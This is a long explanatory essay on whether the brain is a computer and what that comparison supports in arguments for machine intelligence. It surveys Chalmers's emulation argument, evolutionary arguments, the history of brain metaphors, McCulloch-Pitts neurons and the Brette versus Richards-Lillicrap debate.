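# The brain as a computer: what the comparison means and what it supports in arguments about machine intelligence

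## How do people argue from the brain to machine intelligence?

Many predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) start from a comparison between the brain and a computer. Definitions of AGI differ, but here it means a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The brain is a physical thing that thinks, and it seems to do so by processing information. Computers also process information, which is a reason to think such a machine could exist. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about nearly every part of this reasoning, including what it means to call a brain a computer.

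Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that AI would one day do everything people can do, because "the brain is a biological computer" and he saw no reason why a digital computer could not do the same things. He was speaking to graduates at the University of Toronto on 6 June 2025, when it awarded him an honorary doctorate (Kalvapalle, 2025), and he called this the "one sentence summary" of his case (Shimabukuro, 2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, he said this might happen in three, five, maybe ten years, and described the AI of the day as still "so deficient".

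In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal *Daedalus*, Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, takes the brain as his reference point because it is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible. He adds that the brain is roughly a biological approximation to a Turing machine, and so could in theory learn anything computable.

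The existence proof requires only that the brain is a physical object with general intelligence, so it would hold even if brains turned out to be nothing like computers. The remark about Turing machines is a claim about what kind of object the brain is, and it needs some explanation.

### Algorithms and universal machines

An algorithm is a finite set of exact steps that turns an input into an output. Long division is an algorithm, since anyone who follows the steps gets the answer without needing ingenuity. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that only follows such steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes the device as having a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Its current state and the symbol under the head determine what it prints, which way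 it moves and which state it enters next. For example, a machine with two states can print 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. In state one it prints 0, moves right and enters state two. In state two it prints 1, moves right and returns to state one.

A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, so "computable" in Turing's sense means computable in principle. Some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide.

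A machine with one fixed table of rules does one job. Turing also proved that there is a universal machine, which can do whatever any other machine does if that machine's table is written in code on its tape. *The Computational Theory of Mind*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that an ordinary laptop can do this too until it runs out of memory. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that Turing machines capture every step-by-step procedure. Hassabis must have the universal machine in mind, since most Turing machines can do very little. He also moves from running an algorithm to learning one, which is a further step because somebody has to write the code on the universal machine's tape.

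### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers wrote the argument out in numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses it as the opening move in a longer case that machines far more intelligent than people will follow machines of human level. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. A simulation is a computation that tracks how the states of another system change over time, and an emulation, in his usage, is a simulation close enough to reproduce the approximate patterns of the original's behaviour. The argument then runs:

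1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate it.
3. An emulation of it would be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

The first premise is that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Chalmers argues that every organ of the body appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to make an exception of the brain. A heart is also a machine by this definition, so the premise does not amount to a claim that the brain is a computer.

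Chalmers supports the second premise with two arguments. The first is that if a computation can simulate microphysical processes to any desired precision, it can also simulate any machine built out of them. The second is that our understanding of biological mechanisms and our ability to simulate them both keep growing, with no apparent limit.

The third premise is partly a matter of definition. An emulation is defined here as something that behaves roughly as the brain does, and Chalmers stipulates that only behaviour and dispositions to behave count as intelligence in this argument.

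Each premise has opponents. Some dualists, who hold that a nonphysical part of the mind affects the brain, deny the first. The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose held, on different grounds, that no computing machine can match human thought. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block held that even a perfect emulation might have no mind. Chalmers thinks all of them are wrong, but he can answer Lucas, Dreyfus and Penrose without refuting them, because his argument does not require the artificial system to be a digital computer. If the brain uses some quantum process that no algorithm captures, as Penrose believes, engineers might build a device that uses it too. This makes the argument harder to refute, but it also means that the conclusion is about artificial systems in general, not computers specifically.

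By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, gives a timetable. He thinks it more than likely that by 2100 scientists will be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and the way those connections change. He allows another century to simulate whatever else inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout matters to intelligent behaviour, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these estimates are rough and intuitive.

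A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because if a defeater were anything that prevents AI, the conclusion would be only that AI will arrive unless something prevents it. Even so, Prinz (2013) thought that the qualifiers made Chalmers's larger conclusion about superintelligence much less dramatic. If the conclusion allows centuries for superintelligence to arrive, nobody now alive would see it without a great extension of human life, and its likelihood depends on how likely the defeaters are.

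### The argument from evolution

Chalmers also argues for the same conclusion from evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight or intelligence of its own. People have both, so they should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made the point in the 1970s by comparison with flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes this as a common argument for the feasibility of AGI.

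Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, looked for the premises that the short version leaves out and found that it covers two different arguments. In one, evolution's success shows that intelligence is not an especially hard problem, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. This argument also needs the premise that whatever is not hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers. Support for that premise has to come from outside biology, from independent confidence in engineers, and a reader with enough of that confidence doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

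On the other reading, engineers could rerun evolution on computers, breeding programs by variation and selection. The extra premise here is about computing power, and Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate how much would be needed. They started from about 10<sup>24</sup> neurons in the world's insects, a deliberately high figure, and raised it to 10<sup>25</sup> to allow for other animals. Simulating a billion years of that activity in one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> arithmetic operations a second (FLOP/s). The most powerful supercomputer of the time managed about 10<sup>16</sup>, and another century of the usual growth in computing power would not have closed the gap. A breeder who selected only for intelligence would waste far less effort than nature did, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much less, since the saving might be 5 orders of magnitude or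 25.

Both readings rely on the premise that if evolution produced human intelligence, then it was not very hard for evolution to do so. But every species able to ask how hard it was lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. We would find ourselves on such a planet whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, so our existence doesn't show that it evolves easily.

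Shulman and Bostrom reply partly with evidence that is not subject to this filter, such as the intelligence of octopuses. The octopus lineage split from ours very long ago, and people would exist to ask the question whether or not octopuses had become intelligent, so their intelligence is some evidence that evolving it is not extraordinarily hard. The strength of such evidence depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. Some answers remove the objection, while others still allow human-level intelligence to be exceedingly hard to evolve, although the evolutionary record rules out many particular ways in which it might be. Chalmers, in his reply to critics, took the objection seriously enough to rely mainly on the emulation argument and give evolution a secondary role.

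### Five claims inside the comparison

People who say that the brain is a computer may mean that it literally is one, that it computes, that a computer can simulate it, that the mind does not depend on what it is made of, or that computers resemble brains. They can easily move from one claim to another without noticing. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle kept some of these claims apart. He thought it obvious that a computer can simulate a brain and that a mind is not a computer program, and he treated whether the brain is a digital computer as a separate question.

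The claim that the brain is a computer, in the strict sense, means that it is a programmable, general-purpose device. A person with a pencil and enough paper fits this description, since they can carry out the steps for long division or any other procedure they are given. But it does not follow that seeing, remembering and deciding are themselves computations, which is the claim that matters here. Searle makes this point with long division. He knows that he is following an algorithm when he divides, but it is a further hypothesis that the unnoticed processes in his head follow algorithms too. A brain also does not have to be programmable to compute, since most Turing machines are not programmable. Computationalism, the view that thinking is computation carried out by the brain, requires only that the brain computes.

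Even if the brain computes, it doesn't follow that a digital computer can simulate it, because not all computation is digital. A geometer with ruler and compass follows an exact procedure, but on lengths that vary continuously. A digital computer works with separate symbols and can only approximate those lengths. If neurons also compute with continuous quantities, the argument also needs the premise that a close approximation is good enough.

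A successful brain simulation would not show that the mind is independent of its material, either. A simulated storm produces no real rain. To conclude that a simulated brain has a mind, one must also assume that thinking is more like long division than rain, because a machine that carries out the steps of long division has really done the sum.

The usual source for that premise is functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines this as the doctrine that what makes something a thought or a pain is the role it plays in a cognitive system, whatever its internal constitution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that anything that catches mice is a mouse trap, whereas a diamond has to be made of carbon. Functionalism differs from the older doctrine of behaviourism, on which only outward behaviour matters. Functionalists think that two creatures could behave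 alike but differ internally, and that this difference matters.

Functionalism by itself does not mention computation, but computational functionalism holds that carrying out the right computation is enough for having a mind, including consciousness. Egan, in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, uses Chalmers's distinction between the thesis that the right computation suffices for a mind and the thesis that computation explains how cognition works. A psychologist can explain cognition computationally without believing that the right program would have a mind. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, describes one account on which, if the brain computes by manipulating the rate and timing of nerve impulses according to an algorithm, a silicon chip with the right functional organisation could carry out the same computation.

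The remaining claim is that computers resemble brains, and it does not follow from independence of material. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel, but it also needs the right structure, which a brass doorknob lacks. Similarly, a mind might be possible in silicon even if every silicon machine now in use has the wrong organisation for one. Computers may not need to resemble brains to be intelligent, if Moravec's comparison with flight is a good one, since aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

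### Intelligence, consciousness and dates

The word "mind" covers both intelligence, which is what a system can do, and consciousness, which is whether there is anything it is like to be that system. The argument has to keep the two separate. In Searle's example, he and a pocket calculator can run the same algorithm for long division, but only he does so consciously. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so the emulation argument is only about intelligence. He also believes that a system with the brain's computational structure would be conscious, but he argues for that separately, and he points out that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had any inner life. Sutskever's claim is also about what AI will do and learn.

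The comparison also doesn't establish when AGI will arrive. Sutskever spoke of perhaps three to ten years. Hassabis, who draws on the same comparison, said in the *Daedalus* conversation that the systems of the time were not close to AGI, because they lacked true creativity and made elementary mistakes alongside brilliant answers. He suggested training a system on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He left open whether larger versions of existing models would be enough or a few more breakthroughs would be needed. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He thought the bottleneck was finding the right algorithms and that nobody had come close, a reason that has little to do with brains. Someone who accepts every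 premise about the brain can therefore expect AGI in 2030 or in 2300, depending on what they believe about the pace of research.

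## Where did the comparison between minds and machines come from?

People compared living bodies with machines long before anyone built a computer. *The historical context of the computer metaphor of the brain* (Abrahams, 2018) starts with the ancient Greeks, who explained temperament by the flow of four fluids at about the time their engineers were learning to control water. In the second century, the physician Galen held that people are hydraulic automata, like the water-powered figures that imitated animal movements.

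In the 1630s, René Descartes compared the nerves to the pipes that moved the statues in the fountains of royal gardens. He thought that when a fire burns someone's foot, it tugs a thread inside a nerve, the tug opens a pore in the brain, and a fluid flows down to the muscles, which pull the foot away. This explained how a body could react without anyone deciding to move it, but Descartes attributed reasoning and speech to an immaterial soul.

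In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that to reason is to reckon, by which he meant adding and subtracting. In one of his examples, a person adds the ideas of body, life and rationality and gets the idea of a human being. This is close to computationalism, but Hobbes described no mechanism in the brain that could do the sums.

In the nineteenth century, people compared the nerves to telegraph wires and the brain to their central office. The comparison captured the speed of nerve signals and the brain's connection to the rest of the body, and it let doctors explain mental breakdown as a failure of transmission. The telephone exchange then suggested a theory of memory in which the brain links memories much as an operator connects two callers with a wire. Abrahams points out that both comparisons were about passing information on and explained little about where it came from. An exchange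 also needed an operator to decide which lines to connect, and a theory of the brain has to explain how the brain makes decisions.

### When computers were people

The word "computer" originally meant a person who calculates. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, trace the machine back to a group of such people organised to work together. During the French Revolution, the engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce logarithmic and trigonometric tables to as many as 25 decimal places, and he divided the work as a factory would. A few mathematicians at the top chose the formulae, seven or eight people trained in analysis formed the level below, and 70 or 80 unskilled workers did millions of additions and subtractions. Charles Babbage modelled his plan to replace the workers with machinery on Prony's system.

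Prony's tables also changed what people thought of calculation. Enlightenment writers had treated it as a mark of genius, but it looked less impressive once unskilled workers could do millions of calculations. The first intelligence test, which Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published in 1905, included no calculation. In the 1940s, low-paid women still worked as human computers at Los Alamos, doing repetitive arithmetic for the atomic bomb project. Turing's imaginary device of 1936 was an idealised version of a person doing this kind of work with pencil and paper.

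### McCulloch and Pitts's neurons

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician without a degree, were the first to use Turing's mathematics in a theory of the brain. According to *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* (Piccinini, 2004), a group in Chicago was already modelling networks of neurons with the continuous equations of physics, but McCulloch wanted to use logic. Since the 1920s he had been looking for the smallest possible mental event, which either happens or does not, and in 1929 he realized that nerve impulses are also all-or-nothing. A neuron's firing could then stand for a statement that is true or false.

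McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, made five assumptions:

1. A neuron either fires or does not.
2. It fires only if a fixed number of excitatory signals reach it at about the same time.
3. The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse, the junction between two neurons.
4. A single inhibitory signal stops a neuron from firing.
5. The wiring never changes.

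The third assumption is that time advances in equal steps, so what a neuron does now depends only on which neurons fired one step earlier.

Suppose every neuron needs two excitatory signals to fire. If a neuron has two connections from input A and two from input B, either input is enough to fire it, so it computes OR. With one connection from each, it needs both inputs, so it computes AND. Combining these units gives exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The output neuron has two excitatory connections from the OR neuron and one inhibitory connection from the AND neuron, so it fires when the OR neuron fired and the AND neuron did not.

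| A | B | OR neuron, one step later | AND neuron, one step later | Output, two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| fires | silent | fires | silent | fires |
| silent | fires | fires | silent | fires |
| fires | fires | fires | fires | silent |

The output neuron computes "and not" as a single operation, whereas a logic textbook would use a separate NOT. A NOT unit would have to fire when its input was silent, but these neurons never fire without excitation. To build a NOT unit, a designer has to add a neuron that fires all the time and let the input block its effect.

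McCulloch and Pitts proved two main results about networks without loops. First, anyone who knows the wiring can write a logical expression for exactly when each neuron fires, based on which input neurons fired at which earlier steps. Second, for any expression built from "and", "or", "and not" and references to fixed earlier steps, some network behaves as the expression describes, perhaps after a delay. Such expressions cover every logical combination of the inputs except those that are true when all the inputs are silent.

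McCulloch and Pitts illustrated their method with an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment can feel hot, but if it stays there it feels cold. In their network, the neuron for heat fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two. The neuron for cold fires only if the cold receptor fired on both of the previous two steps. They did not claim to have found the real circuit, and pointed out that other networks would produce the same illusion.

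They also argued that some of their assumptions made no difference to the logic. For example, if learning changes the synapses in one network, another network with fixed wiring and loops can behave in the same way. They did not take this as an explanation of how learning happens.

Piccinini shows that McCulloch and Pitts did not prove that their networks can compute whatever a Turing machine can, though many later writers credit them with such a proof. They wrote that such results were "easily shown" but did not show them, and they claimed the full power of a Turing machine only for a network with a tape attached. In the 1950s the logician Stephen Kleene proved that the networks on their own are equivalent to finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states and no tape. A finite automaton cannot check whether brackets match in texts of unlimited length, because the number of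 open brackets it must track could grow without limit. A laptop also has finite memory, so this limit does not count against the comparison between brains and computers.

These results apply only to simplified neurons. McCulloch and Pitts knew that the last two assumptions were false of the nervous system. The second assumption ignores how a neuron's excitability rises and falls after it fires. Neurophysiologists largely ignored the theory, which made no predictions they could test. Piccinini finds it ironic that McCulloch and Pitts simplified neurons so that logic would apply to them, and that others then cited the theory as evidence that the brain computes.

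### From a theory of the brain to a computer

The theory was more useful to engineers. In a 1945 report on the design of the EDVAC, an early electronic computer, the mathematician John von Neumann used McCulloch and Pitts's notation to describe the machine's circuits. An idealised neuron is on or off, like a switch, so he could work out the logic of the machine without deciding what to make the switches from. Engineers now call such units logic gates. Von Neumann also compared the parts of the machine with types of neuron, and called the part that stored data its "memory".

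Some of the likeness between brains and computers comes from von Neumann's description of a computer in terms taken from a theory of the brain. But the machine did not depend on that theory, because Claude Shannon had shown in 1938 that ordinary switching circuits obey the same logic.

Von Neumann became more cautious about the comparison. In *The Computer and the Brain*, unfinished lectures that Yale University Press published in 1958 after his death, he still thought that nerve impulses looked digital, but he listed large differences:

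- Neurons are far slower than electronic components, but also far smaller and more economical with energy.
- The brain does many things at once, whereas the computers of his day mostly did one thing after another.
- A computer worked to ten or twelve decimal digits. He thought the nervous system managed two or three, because it seemed to carry quantities in the frequency of impulses and not in exact digits.
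- Chemical and other continuous processes are mixed in with the impulses.

A long calculation would soon go badly wrong if every step were as imprecise as the brain's. Von Neumann concluded that the brain must use a kind of mathematics quite different from the one people write down.

### From computers to minds

Alan Turing thought that physical similarities between brains and computers mattered little. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he dismissed the similarity that both run on electricity, since Babbage's computer would have been entirely mechanical. He also wrote that the nervous system is certainly not a machine with discrete states. His test was whether a computer could imitate a person in a written conversation, and he thought a digital machine might manage this even if brains work differently. As Gigerenzer and Goldstein put it, he asked whether computers could be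 like minds rather than whether minds are like computers.

Herbert Simon learned to program an IBM 701 in the summer of 1954, and later that summer he began to think of people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. He and Allen Newell then wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems. It compared what it had so far with the theorem to be proved and chose steps that reduced the difference, rather than trying every possible step. Simon and Newell thought people solve problems this way. They first tested the program by having Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students each carry out one subroutine. Simon was delighted when Gigerenzer and Goldstein pointed out that Prony had organized people in much the same way.

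Newell and Simon later claimed that a system for manipulating symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. This claim covers brains as well as computers, because if general intelligence requires such a system, the human brain must be one.

Their approach came at a time when many American psychologists were behaviourists, who explained behaviour by the stimuli that came before it and treated the mind as a closed box. Gigerenzer (2020), in *How to Explain Behavior?*, recalls two attacks on this view. John Garcia found that rats learn to avoid a flavour after a single bout of nausea but hardly learn to avoid it when it comes with an electric shock. The laws of conditioning could not explain this difference. Noam Chomsky argued in 1959 that children could not learn a language by conditioning alone. Programs gave psychologists a way to describe what happens inside the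 mind, because a program's steps are explicit and its predictions can be checked against what people do. Cognitive science developed around this idea. In philosophy, Hilary Putnam's functionalism drew on the comparison with Turing machines.

Simon predicted in 1957 that within ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, and that a computer would be world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. It won by searching enormous numbers of positions, and one of its programmers said that the project had nothing to do with emulating human thought. Its success was evidence that machines can do what people do, but not that people do it the same way.

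### Do scientists turn their tools into theories?

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Mind as Computer*, used this history to argue that scientists often get their theories from their tools. They argued that someone who uses a new tool every day begins to think that what they study works like the tool, and that colleagues accept the idea once they use the tool too. They also gave the example of statistics. After psychologists adopted statistical tests, some proposed that the mind tells two tones apart by running its own statistical test, weighing false alarms against misses.

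The evidence for the second step is fairly good. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies was sympathetic to Simon's ideas and owned a computer, but it had still run no simulations of thinking by 1969. In the mid-1960s the machine was in use for about 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. The comparison gained wide acceptance only after personal computers reached psychology laboratories in the late 1970s. Simon found this explanation convincing.

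He was less happy with the first step, replying that the computer could have suggested the theory only to people already wondering how humans process information, as he had been in his studies of organisations. He also rejected the word "metaphor" in the article's subtitle. In his view, a program that simulates thinking is a theory, just as a set of differential equations is a theory in physics.

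McCulloch and Pitts published their theory before modern computers existed, so they had Turing's mathematics but no machine to copy. This is a difficulty for a simple version of the claim that theories of the mind start from tools. A theory that does start from a tool may still be true. Gigerenzer agrees that such theories can be useful, but he warns that assumptions carry over from the tool. For example, when Simon helped design a program to model human learning, he found it natural to suppose that people did one thing at a time, because computers did. Von Neumann had named this as one way in which brains and computers differ.

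### Words that travelled both ways

The words "computer" and "memory" were used for people before they were used for machines. Von Neumann and others borrowed "memory", the name of a human faculty, for a part of the EDVAC. Other words have moved from machines to people, as when people say that they lack the bandwidth for something or cannot process it. This borrowing can make the comparison look better than it is. The fact that brains and computers are both said to have memory, for example, is not evidence that they share a mechanism. The neuroscientist Romain Brette calls the comparison a double metaphor because of this borrowing.

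Baria and Cross (2021), in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, argue that describing computers in words for minds, and minds in words for computers, does social harm. They think it makes people see the human mind as simpler than it is and computers as wiser than they are, so people trust software too much and don't hold its makers accountable enough. For example, when Stanford Medical Center rolled out COVID-19 vaccines, administrators got doses before front-line staff and blamed an "algorithm". Staff gathered in the lobby and swore at the algorithm, which was a fairly simple formula that a few people had written. Baria and Cross wonder whether the protesters would have blamed the administrators if the word had been "formula".

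Baria and Cross's paper is an essay, not an empirical study, so it does not show whether comparing the brain to a computer changes people's attitudes. They cite experiments in which a change of wording shifted attitudes, such as calling crime a "virus" or a "beast", but those experiments did not test the comparison between brains and computers. The comparison plausibly has some such effect, but they do not measure its size. A harmful effect would not show that the comparison is false, and Baria and Cross say they are not trying to settle whether the brain is a computer.

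### Will this comparison fail like the others?

People have compared the brain to a fountain, a telegraph and a telephone exchange. Nobody believes any of these comparisons now, so some people conclude that the computer metaphor will presumably be abandoned too. Abrahams expects this, and says the metaphor describes current technology as much as it describes the brain. The biologist Matthew Cobb, who wrote the history of brain science *The Idea of the Brain* (2020), is more tentative. He thinks every metaphor eventually hides more than it reveals, and he takes the present arguments about this one as a sign that its end may be near, though he does not know what would replace it.

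The history of these comparisons gives some reason for caution. Confidence that the current one is literally true is little evidence that it is, because Galen was confident too. But the earlier comparisons were partly right. Nerves do carry electrical signals over long distances, for example, as telegraph wires do. Gentner and Grudin's *Ninety Years of Mental Metaphors*, which tracked the metaphors in a psychology journal from the 1890s onwards, found that early psychologists mostly compared the mind to a space or a living creature rather than to a machine.

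The main reply is that computation is a mathematical theory and not only a device. Baria and Cross, who find the reasoning convincing but worry about how the public will understand it, describe the claim as saying that brains, laptops and phones all fit one abstract definition of a computer. That definition does not require silicon or electricity, so Prony's workers fit it too. A new kind of machine would not make it obsolete the way the telephone made the telegraph obsolete.

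This reply works against many of the usual complaints. Abrahams says, for example, that the computer metaphor has no room for learning because it treats the brain as hard-wired. Journalists may use the metaphor that way, but computation does allow for learning. McCulloch and Pitts had a way to account for learning in 1943, and a program can change its own stored values as it runs.

But Descartes's followers could have said something similar. They could have dropped the pipes and fluids and kept the claim that the body obeys the laws of mechanics. That claim is also a general theory, and it has held up much better than the comparison with fountains, partly because it is much less specific about how nerves work. The claim that the brain computes might survive in the same way, by becoming too general to explain anything. Simon recognized this risk. He remarked that any system that changes over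 time can be described as computing something, but that describing it that way is probably not worthwhile.

The failure of the earlier comparisons is a good reason to doubt that the brain shares the particular features of today's computers, such as a separate memory or a fixed program, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it computes at all. To show that the brain computes in a sense that explains anything, someone has to say which computation it carries out and what in the brain carries it out.

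## Is the brain literally a computer?

The answer depends on what a thing must be able to do to count as a computer. In 2022 Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who both work on brains and on AI, wrote that brains are literally computers. In a reply that April, *Brains as Computers*, Brette (2022) argued that they are not. The three agree on most of the facts about brains but disagree about that requirement.

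### The thrown ball

In computer science, a function is computable if some algorithm gives its value for every input. Richards and Lillicrap start from this definition, but they think it would be too broad to call any physical thing that carries out an algorithm a computer. A thrown ball follows a computable curve, and someone who needed to work out a parabola could throw a ball and record where it went. By this standard, the ball would be a computer, and so would almost everything else.

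Computer scientists speak literally of DNA computers, quantum computers and analog computers, though none of these works like a laptop. Richards and Lillicrap conclude that they share generality. On this view, a computer is physical machinery that could in theory compute any computable function, ignoring limits on memory, time and energy. Computer scientists don't call a ball a computer, and it doesn't meet this definition because it can only produce the curve of its own flight.

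They give two main reasons for thinking that brains meet this definition. First, a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program step by step. Second, artificial neural networks can in theory compute any computable function, and real neural circuits are presumably at least as capable. In the best-known proof about artificial networks, each unit can hold a number with as many digits as it needs. No neuron does this, so the assumption is an idealisation, much like Turing's unlimited tape.

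Richards and Lillicrap also say that brains are nothing like laptops. They think people outside computer science usually use "computer" to mean a machine that takes in data, works through it one step at a time and produces an output. Brains do many things at once, and they constantly act on the world that their input comes from. In this sense the brain isn't a computer, and computers are a poor metaphor for it. Richards and Lillicrap therefore see the dispute as one about definitions, and advise researchers to say which definition they are using.

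The philosopher Dorothea Olkowski argues in *The brain is not a computer* that the brain's signalling is too chemically complex and too closely tied to the body to reduce to the yes-or-no logic that she says underlies all computation. But analog computers work with continuous quantities and don't use yes-or-no logic, so her argument shows at most that the brain is not a digital computer.

The psychologist Gary Marcus had answered similar objections a few years earlier in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (2015). He replied to the complaint that brains are parallel and computers serial by pointing out that even desktop computers have always done several things at once. He answered the complaint that brains are analog and computers digital by noting that most early computers were analog and that nobody yet knows which the brain is. He thought the useful question was what kind of computer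 the brain might be. He and two colleagues suggested starting from the field-programmable gate array, a chip made of many small blocks that run at the same time and that engineers can set up for different jobs. They did not think the brain is literally such a chip, but they proposed that it might also be built from a limited set of basic operations, such as storing a sequence or routing information from one region to another. Experiments could support or undermine that proposal, but they mostly cannot test the broader claim that the brain is a computer.

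### The pile of components

Brette agrees that people should define their terms, but he thinks the phrase "can in theory" hides the most important part of the definition. His example is an infinite pile of electronic components. Someone could use the pile to build a circuit for any computable function, so in a sense the pile "can" compute them all, but nobody would call it a computer. To make it one, an engineer would have to add machinery that builds the right circuit from a user's instructions. Brette concludes that a computer is programmable, and that a program is a set of explicit instructions that fully specify in advance what the computer will do.

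Brette makes the same point about neural networks. McCulloch and Pitts's networks of simplified neurons can produce any logical function, but only if someone chooses the connections. In an excerpt from his 2026 book, *The Brain, In Theory*, he explains this using modellers' distinction between variables and parameters. A model's variables change according to its laws as it runs, while its parameters keep the values the modeller set beforehand. In McCulloch and Pitts's networks, the firing of the neurons is a variable and the strengths of the connections are parameters. In a brain, the connections also change, through their own processes and without a modeller to set them.

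The pile is a good objection to the argument from neural networks, which shows that neurons could be wired to compute anything, not that a particular brain can do so with its current wiring. But it isn't an objection to the argument from pencil and paper, because a person can follow new instructions without anyone rewiring them.

In 2022 Brette accepted this. He wrote that an educated person, though not a cat or a young child, might "literally and trivially" be a computer, because an educated person can carry out a procedure such as long multiplication. In the book, he says that neither a brain nor a person can literally be a computer, because neither is programmable. His earlier view seems more plausible. Prony's workers followed instructions for mathematics they did not understand, and that is about as close as a person can come to being programmable. But this gives Richards and Lillicrap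 little support, because the workers' ability to follow instructions does not explain how their brains did other things, such as recognising faces.

### The cat that cannot program itself

If brains are programmable, something must program them. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, a dualist, believed that the mind does. Most neuroscientists do not believe in a separate mind, so they need another explanation of what programs the brain.

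One candidate for the brain's programmer is evolution. Brette replies that evolution doesn't set the connections between neurons. Genes specify proteins and constrain how the brain develops, but the genome contains no map of the brain, not even a rough one of its main areas. He also points out that programming means writing instructions to achieve a goal, whereas natural selection keeps some random changes and discards others without any goal. Taken literally, the claim that evolution programmed the brain therefore implies intelligent design.

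The other candidate for the brain's programmer is the brain itself, which changes its own connections when it learns. But these changes follow biological rules, so the brain can't rewire itself arbitrarily. A cat, for example, can't program itself to play chess. An observer who could rewire the cat's brain at will might get it to play, but then the observer would be the programmer.

The cat example shows that learning in general isn't programming. Human learning is sometimes closer to programming, because a person can read the rules of chess, which are explicit instructions, choose to follow them, and play a legal game an hour later. So whether a brain is programmable may depend on whose brain it is, and a definition that counts human brains as computers but not cat brains is of little use to a neuroscientist who studies both.

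Brette also raises an objection that applies to people as well as cats. A program can determine what happens only if the hardware stays the same while the software changes. Brette draws on the neuroscientist Anthony Bell, who argued that everything in a brain is "soft". Engineers design a computer so that its physical parts don't interfere with its logic, whereas a living brain continually rebuilds its parts, including its synapses.

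Some people agree with Brette that the brain has no separate software but still say that it computes. SciTechDaily's *The Brain's Strange Way of Computing Could Explain Consciousness* presents one such view, called biological computationalism. On this view, the brain mixes discrete events, such as nerve impulses, with continuous ones, such as changes in voltage and chemical concentration, and its need to save energy affects how it does everything. The algorithm can't be separated from the machinery that runs it, because changing the machinery also changes the computation. Supporters of this view treat the lack of separate software as a discovery about what computation in brains is like.

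### Nobody engineered the brain

In *The Brain, In Theory*, Brette (2026) goes beyond the point about programs and argues that the brain is not a "biological computer" because living things are not engineered. Engineers use knowledge to build an object for a purpose, according to a plan, whereas evolution has no purposes, plans or knowledge. Brette thinks computation, representation, information and prediction are all poor concepts for studying how animals think. He prefers to describe the brain as a community of living cells that develops and organises itself.

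The fact that nobody engineered the brain doesn't settle what it does. Nobody engineered the heart either, but it pumps blood, and Marcus compares the brain to a biological computer in this sense. The brain's origin is a more convincing guide to how to study it. Engineers keep a machine's parts separate partly so that they can understand and repair it, but that need didn't shape the brain's evolution. A scientist who looks in the brain for a separate memory or a tidy code may therefore be looking for something that only engineers need.

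Brette also studies *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism. In *Is the Brain a Computer?*, an essay in the Chinese business newspaper *Yicai*, Wang (2026) describes how it avoids harm and changes its behaviour with experience, although it has no neurons. This is a problem for the view that only networks of neurons can produce such behaviour, but less of a problem for computationalism, because the definition of computation doesn't require neurons and a single cell might compute as well.

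Wang reports that the philosopher Tim Crane, reviewing the book in the *Times Literary Supplement*, thought it made a powerful case that there is no reason to believe the brain is literally a computer. In *Nature*, Àlex Gómez-Marín praised it for challenging "ossified theoretical frameworks". Wang, however, finds the case mostly theoretical, with little support from experiments or engineering.

### Does the brain run algorithms?

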